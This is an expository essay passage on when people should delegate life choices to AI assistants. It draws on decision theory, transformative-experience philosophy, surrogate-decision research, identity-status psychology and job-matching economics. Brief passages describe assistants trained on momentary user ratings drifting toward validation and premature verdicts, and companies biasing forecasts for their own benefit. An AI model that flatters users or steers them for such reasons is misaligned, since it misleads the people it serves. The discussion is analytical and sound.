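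Returning to the same restaurant can also mean that Ruth has stopped looking for new ones, so the team needs to measure her willingness to explore as well. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both rate their dinners 4 out of 5 and go back. The team then switches the assistant off for ten dinners. Ruth tries three new restaurants and her neighbour tries none. He may have found what he likes, or he may have lost the habit of looking. To find out which is typical, the team would need to assign some users at random to choose for themselves from the start, then compare the groups.

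### Which choices to hand over

As far as satisfaction goes, Ruth should hand over a choice when

improvement in the result + effort saved > enjoyment of choosing

Suppose she uses her meal scale to measure how much better the assistant's pick suits her, how much effort delegating saves, and how much she enjoys choosing. For dinner out, the assistant's pick might suit her 0.2 better and save effort worth 0.1, but she enjoys reading menus and values that at 0.4. That is more than the 0.3 she would gain by delegating, so she should choose for herself. For a phone contract, the pick again suits her 0.2 better, but delegating saves effort worth 0.5 and she gets no enjoyment from choosing, so she should delegate. When every option is bad, she dislikes choosing, and she may be better off delegating even if the assistant chooses no better than she would.

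People are therefore most likely to benefit from delegating tedious choices between similar products, and choices where they must pick one of several unpleasant options and would blame themselves afterwards. They should usually choose among attractive options themselves, particularly if they enjoy looking. Ruth can also split a choice by having the assistant search 200 restaurants and then picking from the three it finds. This probably preserves most of the benefit of choosing, if the assistant doesn't push one of the three.

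Who takes over the choice matters too. The Asian American children in Iyengar and Lepper's experiment did best when their mothers chose for them, less well when they chose for themselves, and worst when a stranger chose. An assistant from a software company may seem more like the stranger. If Ruth would happily let her mother order for her, the assistant could offer to send her mother the menu.

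## Weighing the stakes and whether the choice can be undone

In the earlier calculation, a bad dinner at the Romanian place was worth 0 to Ruth, so a failed trial lost her one pleasant Thai meal. Suppose instead that a bad dinner there is worth −10, perhaps because the food makes her ill and she spends a week in bed. That cancels the enjoyment of nearly 17 Thai dinners. A Thai dinner is still worth 0.6, a good Romanian dinner is still worth 1, and the assistant is still right 80% of the time.

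If *p* is the chance that the visit goes well and *n* is the number of dinners she has left, trying the place first is better than never trying it when

*p* − 10(1 − *p*) + (*n* − 1)(*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)) > 0.6*n*

With no prediction, *p* is 0.5, so the first dinner is worth −4.5 on average, 5.1 less than Thai. Each later dinner gains only 0.2, so she needs more than 26 dinners to make up the loss. A positive prediction raises *p* to 0.8, and a negative one lowers it to 0.2. The table shows the fewest dinners that make trying worthwhile.

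| What Ruth has to go on | Bad visit worth 0 | Bad visit costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A positive prediction | 1 | 7 |
| No prediction | 2 | 27 |
| A negative prediction | 7 | 107 |

The assistant's prediction is now much more useful, though no more accurate. Over ten dinners with little at stake, it was worth nothing, because Ruth should have tried the place anyway. If she loses 10 from a bad visit, she wouldn't try it without a prediction, and she would get 6.0 from ten Thai dinners. With a prediction, she expects 7.08 if it is positive and 6.0 if it is negative, or 6.54 on average. A perfect prediction would be worth 2.0 to her, compared with 0.3 when little was at stake.

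Accuracy also matters more. If the assistant were right only 70% of the time, Ruth would need 12 dinners to justify a trial even after a positive prediction, so with only ten ahead of her, she could ignore the prediction. These figures are also averages. At 80% accuracy, one in five people who follow a positive prediction still ends up in bed for a week, and someone with exams coming up could sensibly stick to Thai.

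### Keeping a choice open

Ruth can recover from a bad dinner, but some choices would be impossible or too expensive for her to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed such choices, including whether to build on wild land. They showed that a person who will learn more later should count the loss of flexibility against acting now. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

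Suppose Ruth still owns a flat in her old town, and a buyer offers her a price worth 10 to her. If she waits a year, upkeep will reduce that to 9, but she will know by then whether she wants to stay in the city. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will want to stay. If she wants to go back, the flat will be worth 25 to her, because she could never afford to buy it again. If she stays and doesn't sell it, it will be worth nothing to her.

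Waiting is the better choice for Ruth because she can see how she feels before deciding whether to sell the flat. That is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 25 = 13.8, compared with 10 for selling now. If she ignored what she will learn, she should sell now, since selling next year whatever happens brings 9 and keeping the flat whatever happens brings 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The quasi-option value is therefore 13.8 − 9 = 4.8. The calculation uses only averages, so it doesn't depend on Ruth being cautious by temperament.

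A good prediction reduces the value of waiting because it leaves her less to learn. In this example, she should sell at once if she is more than about 94% sure she will stay. An assistant would have to be very accurate to justify that much confidence, and most of the forecasters in the earlier sections were far less accurate.

Waiting also helps only if Ruth learns something while she waits. After a year in the city, she will know whether she likes living there. But she won't learn what it is like to be a parent by spending a year wondering whether to have a child, and if she waits long enough she may no longer be able to have one.

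### Choices that nobody can sample

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that choices like parenthood defeat the usual way of deciding. A transformative experience teaches a person what she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she values. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

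1. On the standard account, Ruth chooses rationally by picking the option with the highest expected value, so she needs some idea of how good each outcome would be for her.
2. How good it would be to have a child depends partly on what being a parent is like.
3. She can learn what it is like only by becoming a parent.
4. So she can't work out the expected value of having a child before she has one.
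5. Having a child may also change her values, and the standard account doesn't settle whether her present or her future values should count.
6. So the standard account can't show that it is rational for her to have a child, or that it is rational not to.

Several philosophers reply that the fourth step doesn't follow, because Ruth could find out how good parenthood would be without finding out what it is like. She could ask parents, or read studies of how satisfied they are. The speed-dating experiment gives this reply some support, since another woman's rating was a useful guide even though it included nothing about what the date would be like.

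Paul answers that statistics can be accurate about a group and still be a poor guide to any one member. That is true, but the standard account is designed for this situation. If 70% of people like Ruth are glad they had children, she can treat parenthood as a gamble with a 70% chance of a good result, as she did with the restaurant.

Villiger raises the more awkward problem that people may value experiences on different scales. Suppose Ruth's friend says that having a child was worth 40 to her. Ruth can't use the number without knowing how her friend's scale relates to her own, just as she couldn't convert a temperature from an unfamiliar scale without two fixed points that both scales share. Villiger doubts that such fixed points exist for the value of experiences. Ratings such as "rather liked" only partly avoid the problem, since Ruth and her friend may mean different things by them. Still,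 people learn a good deal from each other's advice without solving this problem, so it probably makes testimony imprecise rather than useless.

### Whose values should count

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to handle the fifth step. Ruth should score each possible life by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it. If she doesn't know what her future self will value, she assigns a probability to each possibility, as she would with any other uncertainty.

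To see how this works, leave out her past selves and suppose that all her scores use the same scale. Ruth now gives a life without children a 7 and a life with a child a 4. If she stays childless, she will go on giving that life a 7. If she has a child, she will come to give her new life a 9. With a weight of *w* on her present self, parenthood scores

4*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

which is more than 7 if *w* is below 0.4. Now add some uncertainty. If there is only a 70% chance that she will give her life as a parent a 9, and a 30% chance that she will give it a 3, her future self's average falls to 7.2. Parenthood then wins only if *w* is below about 0.06.

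An assistant could in principle help with the 70%, but it can't discover the right weight, because that is a question of how much Ruth owes to the person she will become. Villiger makes the same point and adds that philosophers disagree about the answer.

Paul also objects that a choice can maximise expected value and still not be authentic if Ruth can't grasp, from her own point of view, why the outcome would be good. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, illustrate this with a cult. Someone may know from members' testimony that joining would make her very happy, because she would come to share the cult's values. She doesn't share them now, so that is hardly a reason to join. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for designers, because an assistant that aimed only at its users' later satisfaction would recommend the cult.

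Authenticity is less helpful with parenthood. If Ruth can't grasp what being a parent would be like, she can't base a decision to stay childless on an informed comparison either. Paul suggests she might instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. On that view, the discovery is a reason to choose parenthood, and a forecast of her satisfaction doesn't address that reason.

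### A model of the life she might lead

Register and colleagues propose a "digital life model" for these choices, though nobody has built one. It would have three parts: a simulation of Ruth's mind based on her personal data, a model of her circumstances and of how lives like hers tend to go, and a program that runs the two together hundreds of times for each option. Ruth would get a few typical futures, each with a rough probability and a story written as if by her future self. The stories would describe how her values might have changed, so she could consider whether she endorses the change now.

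They think this would improve on statistics because it would be about Ruth, and on other people's testimony because it would be closer to her own point of view. Villiger, writing a few months earlier about similar ideas, doubts both claims. If Ruth watches a lot of baby videos, the software can use that to predict how much she would value parenthood only if it also has data on how people who watch such videos have taken to it, so the forecast would still rest on other people's experience. A forecast that used only Ruth's past would have no experience of parenthood to draw on. Villiger also suggests that Ruth may learn as much from a real parent who resembled her before having children as she would from the stories.

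The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Ruth needs an accurate forecast and it matters little to her whether the evidence came from other people. The second seems stronger to me, because the real parent has had the experience and the simulation hasn't.

Testing such a model would be hard. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes a risk of circularity, since people can't reliably forecast their own future preferences, and a developer who checks the model against those forecasts is comparing one guess with another. Waiting to ask people how their choices turned out would miss most of the wrong warnings because, as with restaurants, people would mostly avoid the options they were warned against. A forecast may also change the outcome. Register and colleagues note that people may conform to a prediction or rebel against it, and that a forecast about a relationship could affect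 how each partner sees the other. They suggest starting with careers and education, where the data are better and the risks easier to manage.

Predicting what people will like has other dangers. A model trained on ordinary lives may steer people towards conventional ones, a company may bias the forecasts to suit itself, and a vivid story may persuade people whether or not it is accurate.

### Talking to an older self

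One experiment, *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), has tested how persuasive such stories are. Its 192 participants were Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each weighing two options, such as medical school or engineering. Most of the decisions concerned education, work or moving. Each participant uploaded a photo and a voice recording, and software turned these into a talking portrait of them as they might be 30 years after choosing one of the options. They talked to it for about seven to ten minutes.

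The study had five conditions. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way. A second group met a future self who had chosen option A, and a third met one who had chosen option B. A fourth group met both, and a fifth met both plus a future self who had taken a third option generated by the software. For example, someone who loved teaching and was torn between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who was a professor of bioengineering.

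| Group | Outcome | With future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Met B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Met A and B | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Met A, B and C | Chose a third option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The one-sided conversations pulled people towards the option they were shown, but each group had fewer than 40 people, and neither result quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068 and 0.054), though the results for the other two groups did. The large effect of the invented option is partly unsurprising, since nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. Talking to the future selves didn't reliably reduce people's conflict over the decision or increase their sense of agency more than thinking alone did.

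The researchers designed every future self to describe a life that had gone well. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports that they did so because imagining bad futures can cause distress. But a person choosing between two happy stories learns nothing about the risk of either option, just as Ruth, in the restaurant calculation, would learn nothing about the risk of a week in bed if she were told only how good the cabbage rolls can be.

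The experiment also didn't test whether anyone chose better, and the researchers haven't yet shown whether people kept to their new choices or were glad of them. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist quoted by Science News, wished that the control group had talked to another person, as people usually do with a hard decision. Until somebody runs that comparison, designers should assume that a simulated future self can change a user's mind in ten minutes, and they should never show a user only one future self.

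### What language models can tell about a life

A simulated future self can forecast only as well as the language model behind it. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models used facts about each person, such as income, health and marital status, to predict their life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions fitted to the survey data.

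The models were least accurate for unhappy people, those who rated their lives 4 or below. They gave too much weight to education and too little to how free people felt. They also missed most of the differences between countries. Given factors like income and health, Mexicans and Colombians were unusually satisfied and Ethiopians unusually dissatisfied, but the models put everyone near the middle. In the published abstract of *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that such predictions should not replace people's own reports.

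Those models were small and are now old. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (Powdthavee, September 2026) describes a similar test with six newer models and 93,901 people. The models' predictions reflected that richer people tend to be more satisfied and that satisfaction varies more among the poor. But within income groups, the predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers.

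Regressions have the same tendency, and up to a point a sensible forecaster should too. If half the people with Ruth's profile rate their lives at 4 and half at 10, the safest single guess is 7, although it is wrong about all of them. But someone facing a high-stakes choice mostly wants to know the chance of a 4. An assistant for such choices should therefore give a range of outcomes with probabilities, and its designers should check how often it warns people who are later miserable.

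Powdthavee also had one model, Claude Sonnet 5, predict satisfaction again for 2,000 people at each of ten income levels, with everything else about them unchanged. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per level. This resembles a forecast of how a better-paid job would affect someone's satisfaction, but nobody's income had changed, so there was nothing to check it against.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested choices instead of satisfaction. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of invented life stories, which covered details from work and family to the cause of death, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

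| Compared with a person's choice | Correlation | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger does, apparently by picking what most people want. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after removing random answers, about 80% of people prefer the same life in a typical pair, and that the model picks the majority's choice 86% to 92% of the time. When they gave it each person's age, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes, its predictions barely improved. They say their study can't establish whether the model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

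Ruth could use such a model to find out which of two lives most people would prefer. If she belongs to the other 20%, it will mislead her, much as the digital twin did when it answered that everyone likes stuffed cabbage. The participants were also choosing between lives they had never lived, so even a model that predicted every choice correctly would predict only what people want before they have tried either life.

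### When the person can't be asked

Some patients can't explore their options. A man in a coma can't try a ventilator for a month and then say what he thinks of it, so someone else must predict what he would have wanted. Since this prediction doesn't deprive him of the chance to find out for himself, the only question is which prediction to use.

When a patient can't make treatment decisions, doctors usually ask the family. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates separately answered the same hypothetical questions. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71% across studies, ranging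 from 33% to 100%.

Even these figures may overstate how well relatives know what a patient wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, relatives were right 76.5% of the time overall. In one scenario, they predicted with 96% accuracy whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for chance agreement, the relatives showed almost no insight into the individual patient.

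The evidence is mixed on whether talking about preferences beforehand helps people predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from earlier conversations, and *I Wish I Knew* reaches a similar conclusion about couples. But the dementia review includes one small 1994 study in which pairs who had discussed the patient's wishes did considerably better.

A simple rule can predict a patient's wishes about as accurately as the family can. Shalowitz and colleagues predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants. The models predicted whether a person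 would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than the participants' own partners did.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to add a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. They admit that nobody can confirm its predictions with the patient, and that even a patient who recovers may have changed in the meantime. Researchers can still ask people who are able to decide what they would want in imagined situations, then compare their answers with the model's and the relatives' predictions. Where possible, they can also ask patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again if they recover. But answers about imagined situations are also forecasts, and the questionnaire about kidney disease suggests that healthy people expect illness to make them unhappier than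 it does.

Relatives correctly predict a patient's stated wishes only around 70% of the time, so if the aim is to match those wishes, software that does better is worth considering. But some patients may care more about who decides than about what is decided, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people choose in advance between a relative and a predictor. Earp and colleagues report another good suggestion from their critics, that the software draft a person's instructions while she is still well. She can then correct its mistakes, and she may find out what she wants while doing so.

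### Five criteria and four choices

To decide whether to accept a prediction or run a trial, Ruth can ask:

1. How much harm would a failed trial do, and to whom?
2. Can she undo it?
3. How many times will she use what she learns?
4. How good is the best available prediction?
5. Does she value the search itself?

| | Shellfish she may be allergic to | A music genre | A degree subject | Parenthood |
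|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a failed trial | Possibly fatal | A few dull minutes | A year or more, and fees | Serious, and a child shares it |
| Reversible? | Not always | Yes | Partly | No |
| Later uses | Hundreds of meals | Thousands of songs | One or two enrolments, then years of work | One child or a few |
| Best prediction | A medical test | Fair, and easy to check | Some help, mainly in ruling things out | Weak for any one person |
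| Value of the search | None | High for many listeners | Often high | Part of the life itself |

If Ruth has any reason to suspect a shellfish allergy, she should take the shortcut and have a doctor test her. Villiger puts the chance of an allergic reaction at roughly 3%. Suppose a severe one would count as a loss of 1,000 points on her meal scale, and that adding shellfish to her diet would improve each later dinner by 0.2 points on average. If every reaction were severe, trying shellfish without a test would lose her 30 points on average, and she would need 150 dinners to make up for it. A test would lose her far fewer points, and she loses nothing by learning of an allergy from a doctor instead of from a reaction. An assistant that uses her restaurant ratings to predict whether she would enjoy prawns can't tell from them whether she is allergic, so its designers should make sure it asks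 about allergies before recommending prawns to her.

With music, every criterion favours trying. If the assistant predicts that a user will dislike jazz, she can play three songs and find out. Predictions are still useful for choosing the songs, since a bad introduction could put her off.

A degree subject falls in between. As with jobs, Ruth can use predictions to rule out the worst options, then try the rest with little commitment by sitting in on lectures or taking a summer course. If her university lets her choose a main subject after the first year, the delay has quasi-option value because she will spend that year learning what the subjects are like. People also change fields later, though this can take extra time and money.

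Two subjects, such as medicine and philosophy, may also be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that they offer different kinds of value and neither is better overall, but they aren't equally good either. More data won't settle such a choice. Chang thinks a person can settle it by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. Villiger points out that software can't detect this from behaviour, since someone who has committed to tennis chooses it over football just as reliably as someone who always liked it more. An assistant that ranks medicine at 81% and philosophy at 79% may therefore hide from a student that the decision is hers to make.

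Parenthood fares worst on most of the criteria. The stakes are high, she can't undo it, and she can learn little about her own case from the available forecasts. She can't make up for this by trying it first, although a week looking after her nephew would give her some idea of the tiredness. Predictions can still help with narrower questions, such as whether she could afford childcare or how likely she is to conceive at 38. She should also talk to parents who used to be like her, including some who found it hard. She will learn something by waiting to see whether she and Daniel stay together, but probably not by waiting until she feels certain.

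## Advising young people who are still working out who they are

Teenagers' values change even without a major event such as having a child, and they may have to choose school subjects during that time. Suppose Ruth's cousin Ana, who is 16, asks an assistant what career would suit her. A prediction could help her, but it could also stop her from considering other careers.

### Four ways of having an identity, or not

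The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson described life as a series of conflicts. The main one in adolescence and early adulthood is between identity and role confusion. According to *Identity construction among deaf adolescents and young adults*, he thought young people need freedom to try different roles, and that those who never settle the conflict struggle to take on adult responsibilities.

In 1966 the psychologist James Marcia made identity development measurable by asking whether a person had explored alternatives and whether they had committed to one. The combinations of answers give four identity statuses.

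| Status | Explored? | Committed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | No | No | Leo hasn't thought about work and isn't trying to |
| Foreclosure | No | Yes | Priya will be a pharmacist like her mother and has never considered anything else |
| Moratorium | Exploring now | Not yet | Tom is torn between law and cooking and is trying both |
| Achievement | Yes | Yes | Nadia tried laboratory work and teaching, then chose teaching |

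Priya and Nadia would both answer a question about their plans with confidence, and only their histories differ. Marcia and Archer assume that an identity works for a limited time, after which a person explores again, so even Nadia may not have finished exploring.

### How researchers tell them apart

The original method is a long interview. Archer and Waterman give a version for younger teenagers in *Identity Status Interview*. The interviewer asks what attracts them to a field and what doesn't, which other fields they have considered and how seriously, whether their parents have a preference, and how willing they would be to change plans if something better came along. If a teenager asks what "better" means, the interviewer says it means better by the teenager's own standards.

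Questionnaires are quicker. Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues (2017), in *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, combined answers from 7,906 people in Flanders aged 14 to 30. Participants rated 25 statements, such as "I have decided on the direction I want to follow in my life", and the researchers grouped those who gave similar answers.

The exploration statements quoted in that study are about what people do now. If Nadia stops looking once she becomes a teacher, she will report strong commitment and little exploration, and she may end up in the same category as Priya. Verschueren and colleagues found 26% of employed people in foreclosure, compared with 13% of college students. Some of those workers probably never looked around, but others may have explored earlier and stopped.

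### Who moves, and who stays

Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia (2010), in *Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood*, combined 124 studies. In those that followed the same people over time, an average of 36% moved forward in identity development, 15% moved back and 49% stayed where they were. The share in moratorium (exploring identities without committing to one) rose until about age 19 and then fell. Many people still hadn't reached achievement (committing to an identity after exploring) by young adulthood.

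*Change Within Stability* (Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2026) followed 105 Swedes for longer, interviewing them four times about work, relationships, parenthood and balancing work with family.

| Number of people in | Age 25 | Age 29 | Age 33 | Age 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 45 | 47 | 60 | 64 |
| Foreclosure | 34 | 41 | 36 | 38 |
| Moratorium | 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Diffusion | 11 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

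By age 39 nearly everyone had committed to something, but the number in foreclosure had hardly changed, and 15 people were in foreclosure at all four interviews. After age 29, moves between foreclosure and achievement were rarer than expected by chance. So a teenager who settles early without looking around won't necessarily explore later, when she may have a job and children.

She may still come to feel that the choice is hers. One of the Swedes, Markus, said at 33 that he hadn't chosen his profession and had ended up in real estate by coincidence. At 39 he still thought so, but he had started his own company and said the work fitted his interests and his talent for spatial problems. The interviews can't show whether he discovered a match or grew into one.

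### Is foreclosure bad for people?

In the research that Verschueren and colleagues review, foreclosed people, who have made commitments without exploring, score high on self-esteem and well-being, as do people in achievement. People in moratorium and diffusion report more depression and anxiety. These findings are evidence against the idea that exploration is essential. Larsson and colleagues cite a proposal by the psychologist Wim Meeus that having commitments matters most, however a person came to them. On that view, an assistant that gave Ana a career to commit to might be helping her.

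There are reasons to be careful about concluding that foreclosure is good for people. *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence* (Branje, de Moor and colleagues, 2021) reports inconsistent evidence on whether identity affects well-being or well-being affects identity. The foreclosed group may also lose its unhappy members. If Priya comes to hate pharmacy and starts questioning it, researchers will classify her as in moratorium, so the people still in foreclosure are disproportionately those whose inherited plan suits them. Even if she stays and is content, she can't report how much she would have enjoyed a job she never considered.

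More exploration may lower well-being for a while, though, according to *The Early Identity Exploration Scale*. The discomfort may be worth it. *Age Patterns in Dual‐Cycle Identity Processes and Their Associations With Life Satisfaction* cites a study in which adolescents who explored more before changing schools adjusted better to the new one.

Some exploration doesn't lead to a decision. Koen Luyckx and colleagues distinguish ruminative exploration, in which a person keeps returning to the same questions with worry and indecision, from looking at many options and from examining a choice already made. Verschueren and colleagues put 14% of their sample in a category they call troubled diffusion, made up of people who have weak commitments and ruminate a lot. They tend to have the worst psychological adjustment of all the groups. An assistant that is available at any hour and always has more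 careers to suggest could plausibly make their rumination worse.

A bit of security may help people explore. Branje and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents who had a firmer sense of identity than usual one year explored more actively the next. An assistant therefore shouldn't try to shake Ana's confidence in everything at once.

How much exploration is worth also depends on a young person's family, circumstances and culture. Someone who must earn money at 18 has less time to explore, and *Age Patterns in Dual‐Cycle Identity Processes* cites research suggesting that low engagement with identity questions may be adaptive for adolescents in poor material conditions. In some cultures, a teenager may regard her parents' choice of career as partly her own, as the Asian American children in Iyengar and Lepper's experiment may have regarded their mothers' choice of anagrams, though a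 career matters much more. She would still count as foreclosed in Marcia's scheme if she had considered nothing else. The benefits of commitment seem less tied to one culture, since *Identity Matters for Well-Being* reports that adolescents with firm commitments are better adjusted across different cultures.

### How an assistant could close the question

Suppose Ana mentions that she likes biology and looking after her little brother. The assistant replies that she sounds like a future nurse, and saves that guess. When she asks for something to do over the summer, it suggests volunteering at a hospital. When she wants a book, it picks a nurse's memoir, and when she needs help with an application essay, it drafts a story about how she has always wanted to care for people. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they leave her little chance to find out what else she likes.

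Suggestions concentrated in one field can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose an assistant suggests 40 activities over a year to a young person named Ana, 32 of them related to nursing, and she tries them all. If she enjoys three quarters of each kind, she will have enjoyed 24 nursing activities and 6 others. An assistant that counts successes will conclude that nursing suits her four times as well as everything else, even though she enjoyed the same share of both. Ana could easily make the same mistake. The designer can fix this by having the assistant compare rates, but Ana will still learn very little about any other field from eight activities spread across all of them.

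Parents also steer their children, often more forcefully. But Priya knows that her mother is a pharmacist and can take that into account. Ana may think the nursing idea was her own, because the assistant based it on her remarks.

The assistant could instead widen Ana's search. Branje and colleagues describe research on how adolescents help each other explore in conversation. The adolescents make it safe to talk, clarify and elaborate on ideas, and keep returning to a keyword they have found. The use of keywords suggests that labels can be useful if they are broad enough. "Explaining things to children" would let Ana consider nursing, teaching, speech therapy and illustrating textbooks, whereas "nurse" covers only one job.

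Deliberately helping young people explore who they are can work. The Identity Project, an eight-session high-school programme that Branje and colleagues describe, increased students' exploration of their ethnic and racial backgrounds and then their clarity about that part of their identity. These changes were associated with higher self-esteem, fewer depressive symptoms and better grades a year later. The programme didn't deal with careers, and people rather than an AI ran it, so it offers an assistant's designers some encouragement but not much more.

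### What the research on AI has measured

Teenagers may find it easier to try out an idea about themselves on software than on a classmate. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) argues that a non-judgemental AI gives adolescents a place to explore "possible selves". *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) agrees that AI can make this exploration less risky, but points out that users often experience the immediate effects as confidence and validation. Developers who train a model on what users like in the moment will reward it for producing those feelings, whether or not users understand themselves any better.

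The most worrying evidence comes from college applications. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, describes a 2025 study of US adolescents by Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long. Essays that students wrote with a language model were less personally meaningful and represented them less well than essays they wrote alone. But the students thought the AI essays were better, which made them less confident in their own abilities. The review also describes work by Wise and colleagues on young adults who had trouble getting other people to help them write about themselves and often turned to AI. The researchers feared that AI would displace valuable conversations with friends and family, but they also saw potential for it to guide deeper self-exploration.

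However, a student who submits a bland essay might still have worked out a great deal about who they are while rejecting three drafts. None of these studies measured whether AI use moved teenagers towards identity foreclosure or achievement. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), which surveyed Chinese middle-school students, treated identity as a possible cause of trust in chatbots rather than as a result of using them. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* looked at how adolescents use Snapchat's My AI chatbot and how they react to it emotionally. *AI-Mediated Self* calls for studies that follow people over time.

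Such a study would need a comparison group. In the research that Kroger and colleagues combined, 36% of young people moved forward anyway, so a company that found the same share among its users would have no evidence that its assistant had helped. The company could randomly give some students an assistant that names a career early and others one that names it later. Interviewers who don't know which assistant each student used would then assess everyone before the study and again a year or two after.

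### Ana asks what career would suit her

Ana tells the assistant that she likes biology, draws a lot and looks after her brother. She has to choose her school subjects in six weeks, and she asks what career would suit her.

One assistant tells Ana that she should become a children's nurse. It explains how this fits what she said, lists the subjects she needs and offers to draw up a plan. The answer takes a minute, and Ana feels relieved. It may be right, but the assistant has based it on only three facts. Ana might drop art because nurses don't need it, and if she later finds she dislikes hospitals, she may have to make up the subjects she missed. The bigger risk is that she never looks at anything else.

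Another assistant, borrowing from Archer and Waterman, starts by asking Ana what she enjoys and finds tedious about looking after her brother, what else she has considered and what her parents hope for. She writes that she likes explaining things to him but hates it when he is ill. The assistant mentions nursing, teaching and medical illustration as possibilities to test rather than a verdict. It helps her arrange an afternoon with someone in each job and asks her to write down afterwards what she would happily do again. It also looks for subjects that would keep all three careers open. It saves her notes but doesn't record her as a "future nurse".

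This takes three afternoons and leaves her unsure for several weeks. Somebody has to find a willing nurse, teacher and illustrator, which is easier for families with contacts. One afternoon may mislead her, just as a single dinner can mislead Ruth. She may also like this answer less, since she asked for a career and was given tasks. For that reason alone, a company that trains its assistant on immediate ratings could end up with one that gives the first answer.

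For Ana, the second answer seems better because she has hardly explored and the trials take little effort. Her exploration needs a stopping point, so the assistant should agree with her that she will choose her subjects in week five and may change her mind about the career later. If she comes back every night with the same worry, the assistant should stop adding options and help her pick one thing to try that week, or suggest that she talk to someone she trusts.

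The other teenagers need different help. Leo may need to spend an afternoon on something interesting before any question about careers means much to him. Tom has already tried law and cooking, so a frank opinion about which seems to suit him might help him decide. If Priya asks how to become a pharmacist, the assistant could ask once whether she has considered anything else. If she says she hasn't and doesn't want to, it should help her apply.

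## Estimating what early-career exploration is worth

Ana may learn from an afternoon with a teacher that she likes explaining things to a class, but not whether she would still like it after ten years of marking. Economists use the term match quality for how well a particular person suits a particular job, and they have tried to estimate how much people gain by discovering it early in their careers. The estimates vary widely, partly because someone who changes jobs may have learned about herself, become more skilled, or found an employer who pays more.

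### Trying the risky job first

William Johnson's *A Theory of Job Shopping* (1978) and Boyan Jovanovic's *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979) treat match quality as an experience quality in Nelson's sense, because workers learn how well a job suits them by doing it. They leave if the evidence is bad enough. Robert Miller's *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984) treats occupations as the arms of a multi-armed bandit and works out the best order to try them in. Young workers should start with risky occupations, because they can leave a bad match and stay in a good one for decades.

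Suppose Ana finishes college at 22 and could work as a teacher or an illustrator. If we count both pay and enjoyment, a year of teaching is worth 7 to her if it suits her and 5 if it doesn't. A year of illustrating is worth 10 if it suits her and 1 if it doesn't. Each job has an even chance of suiting her, and she will know whether it does after a year in it. The table shows what she can expect on average over a 40-year career.

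| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Each later year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach throughout | 6 | 6 | 6 | 240 |
| Teach first, then try illustrating | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | 315.5 |
| Illustrate first, then teach if it goes badly | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 317.5 |

Teaching is the better job on average, but Ana should start with illustration because, if it suits her, she never needs to try anything else. But the order matters much less than trying illustration at some point, which is worth over 75 points to her.

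Ana should let an assistant's prediction replace this trial only if it makes her more than about 97% sure that illustration would suit her badly, because wrongly rejecting illustration would lose her 4 points a year for the rest of her career.

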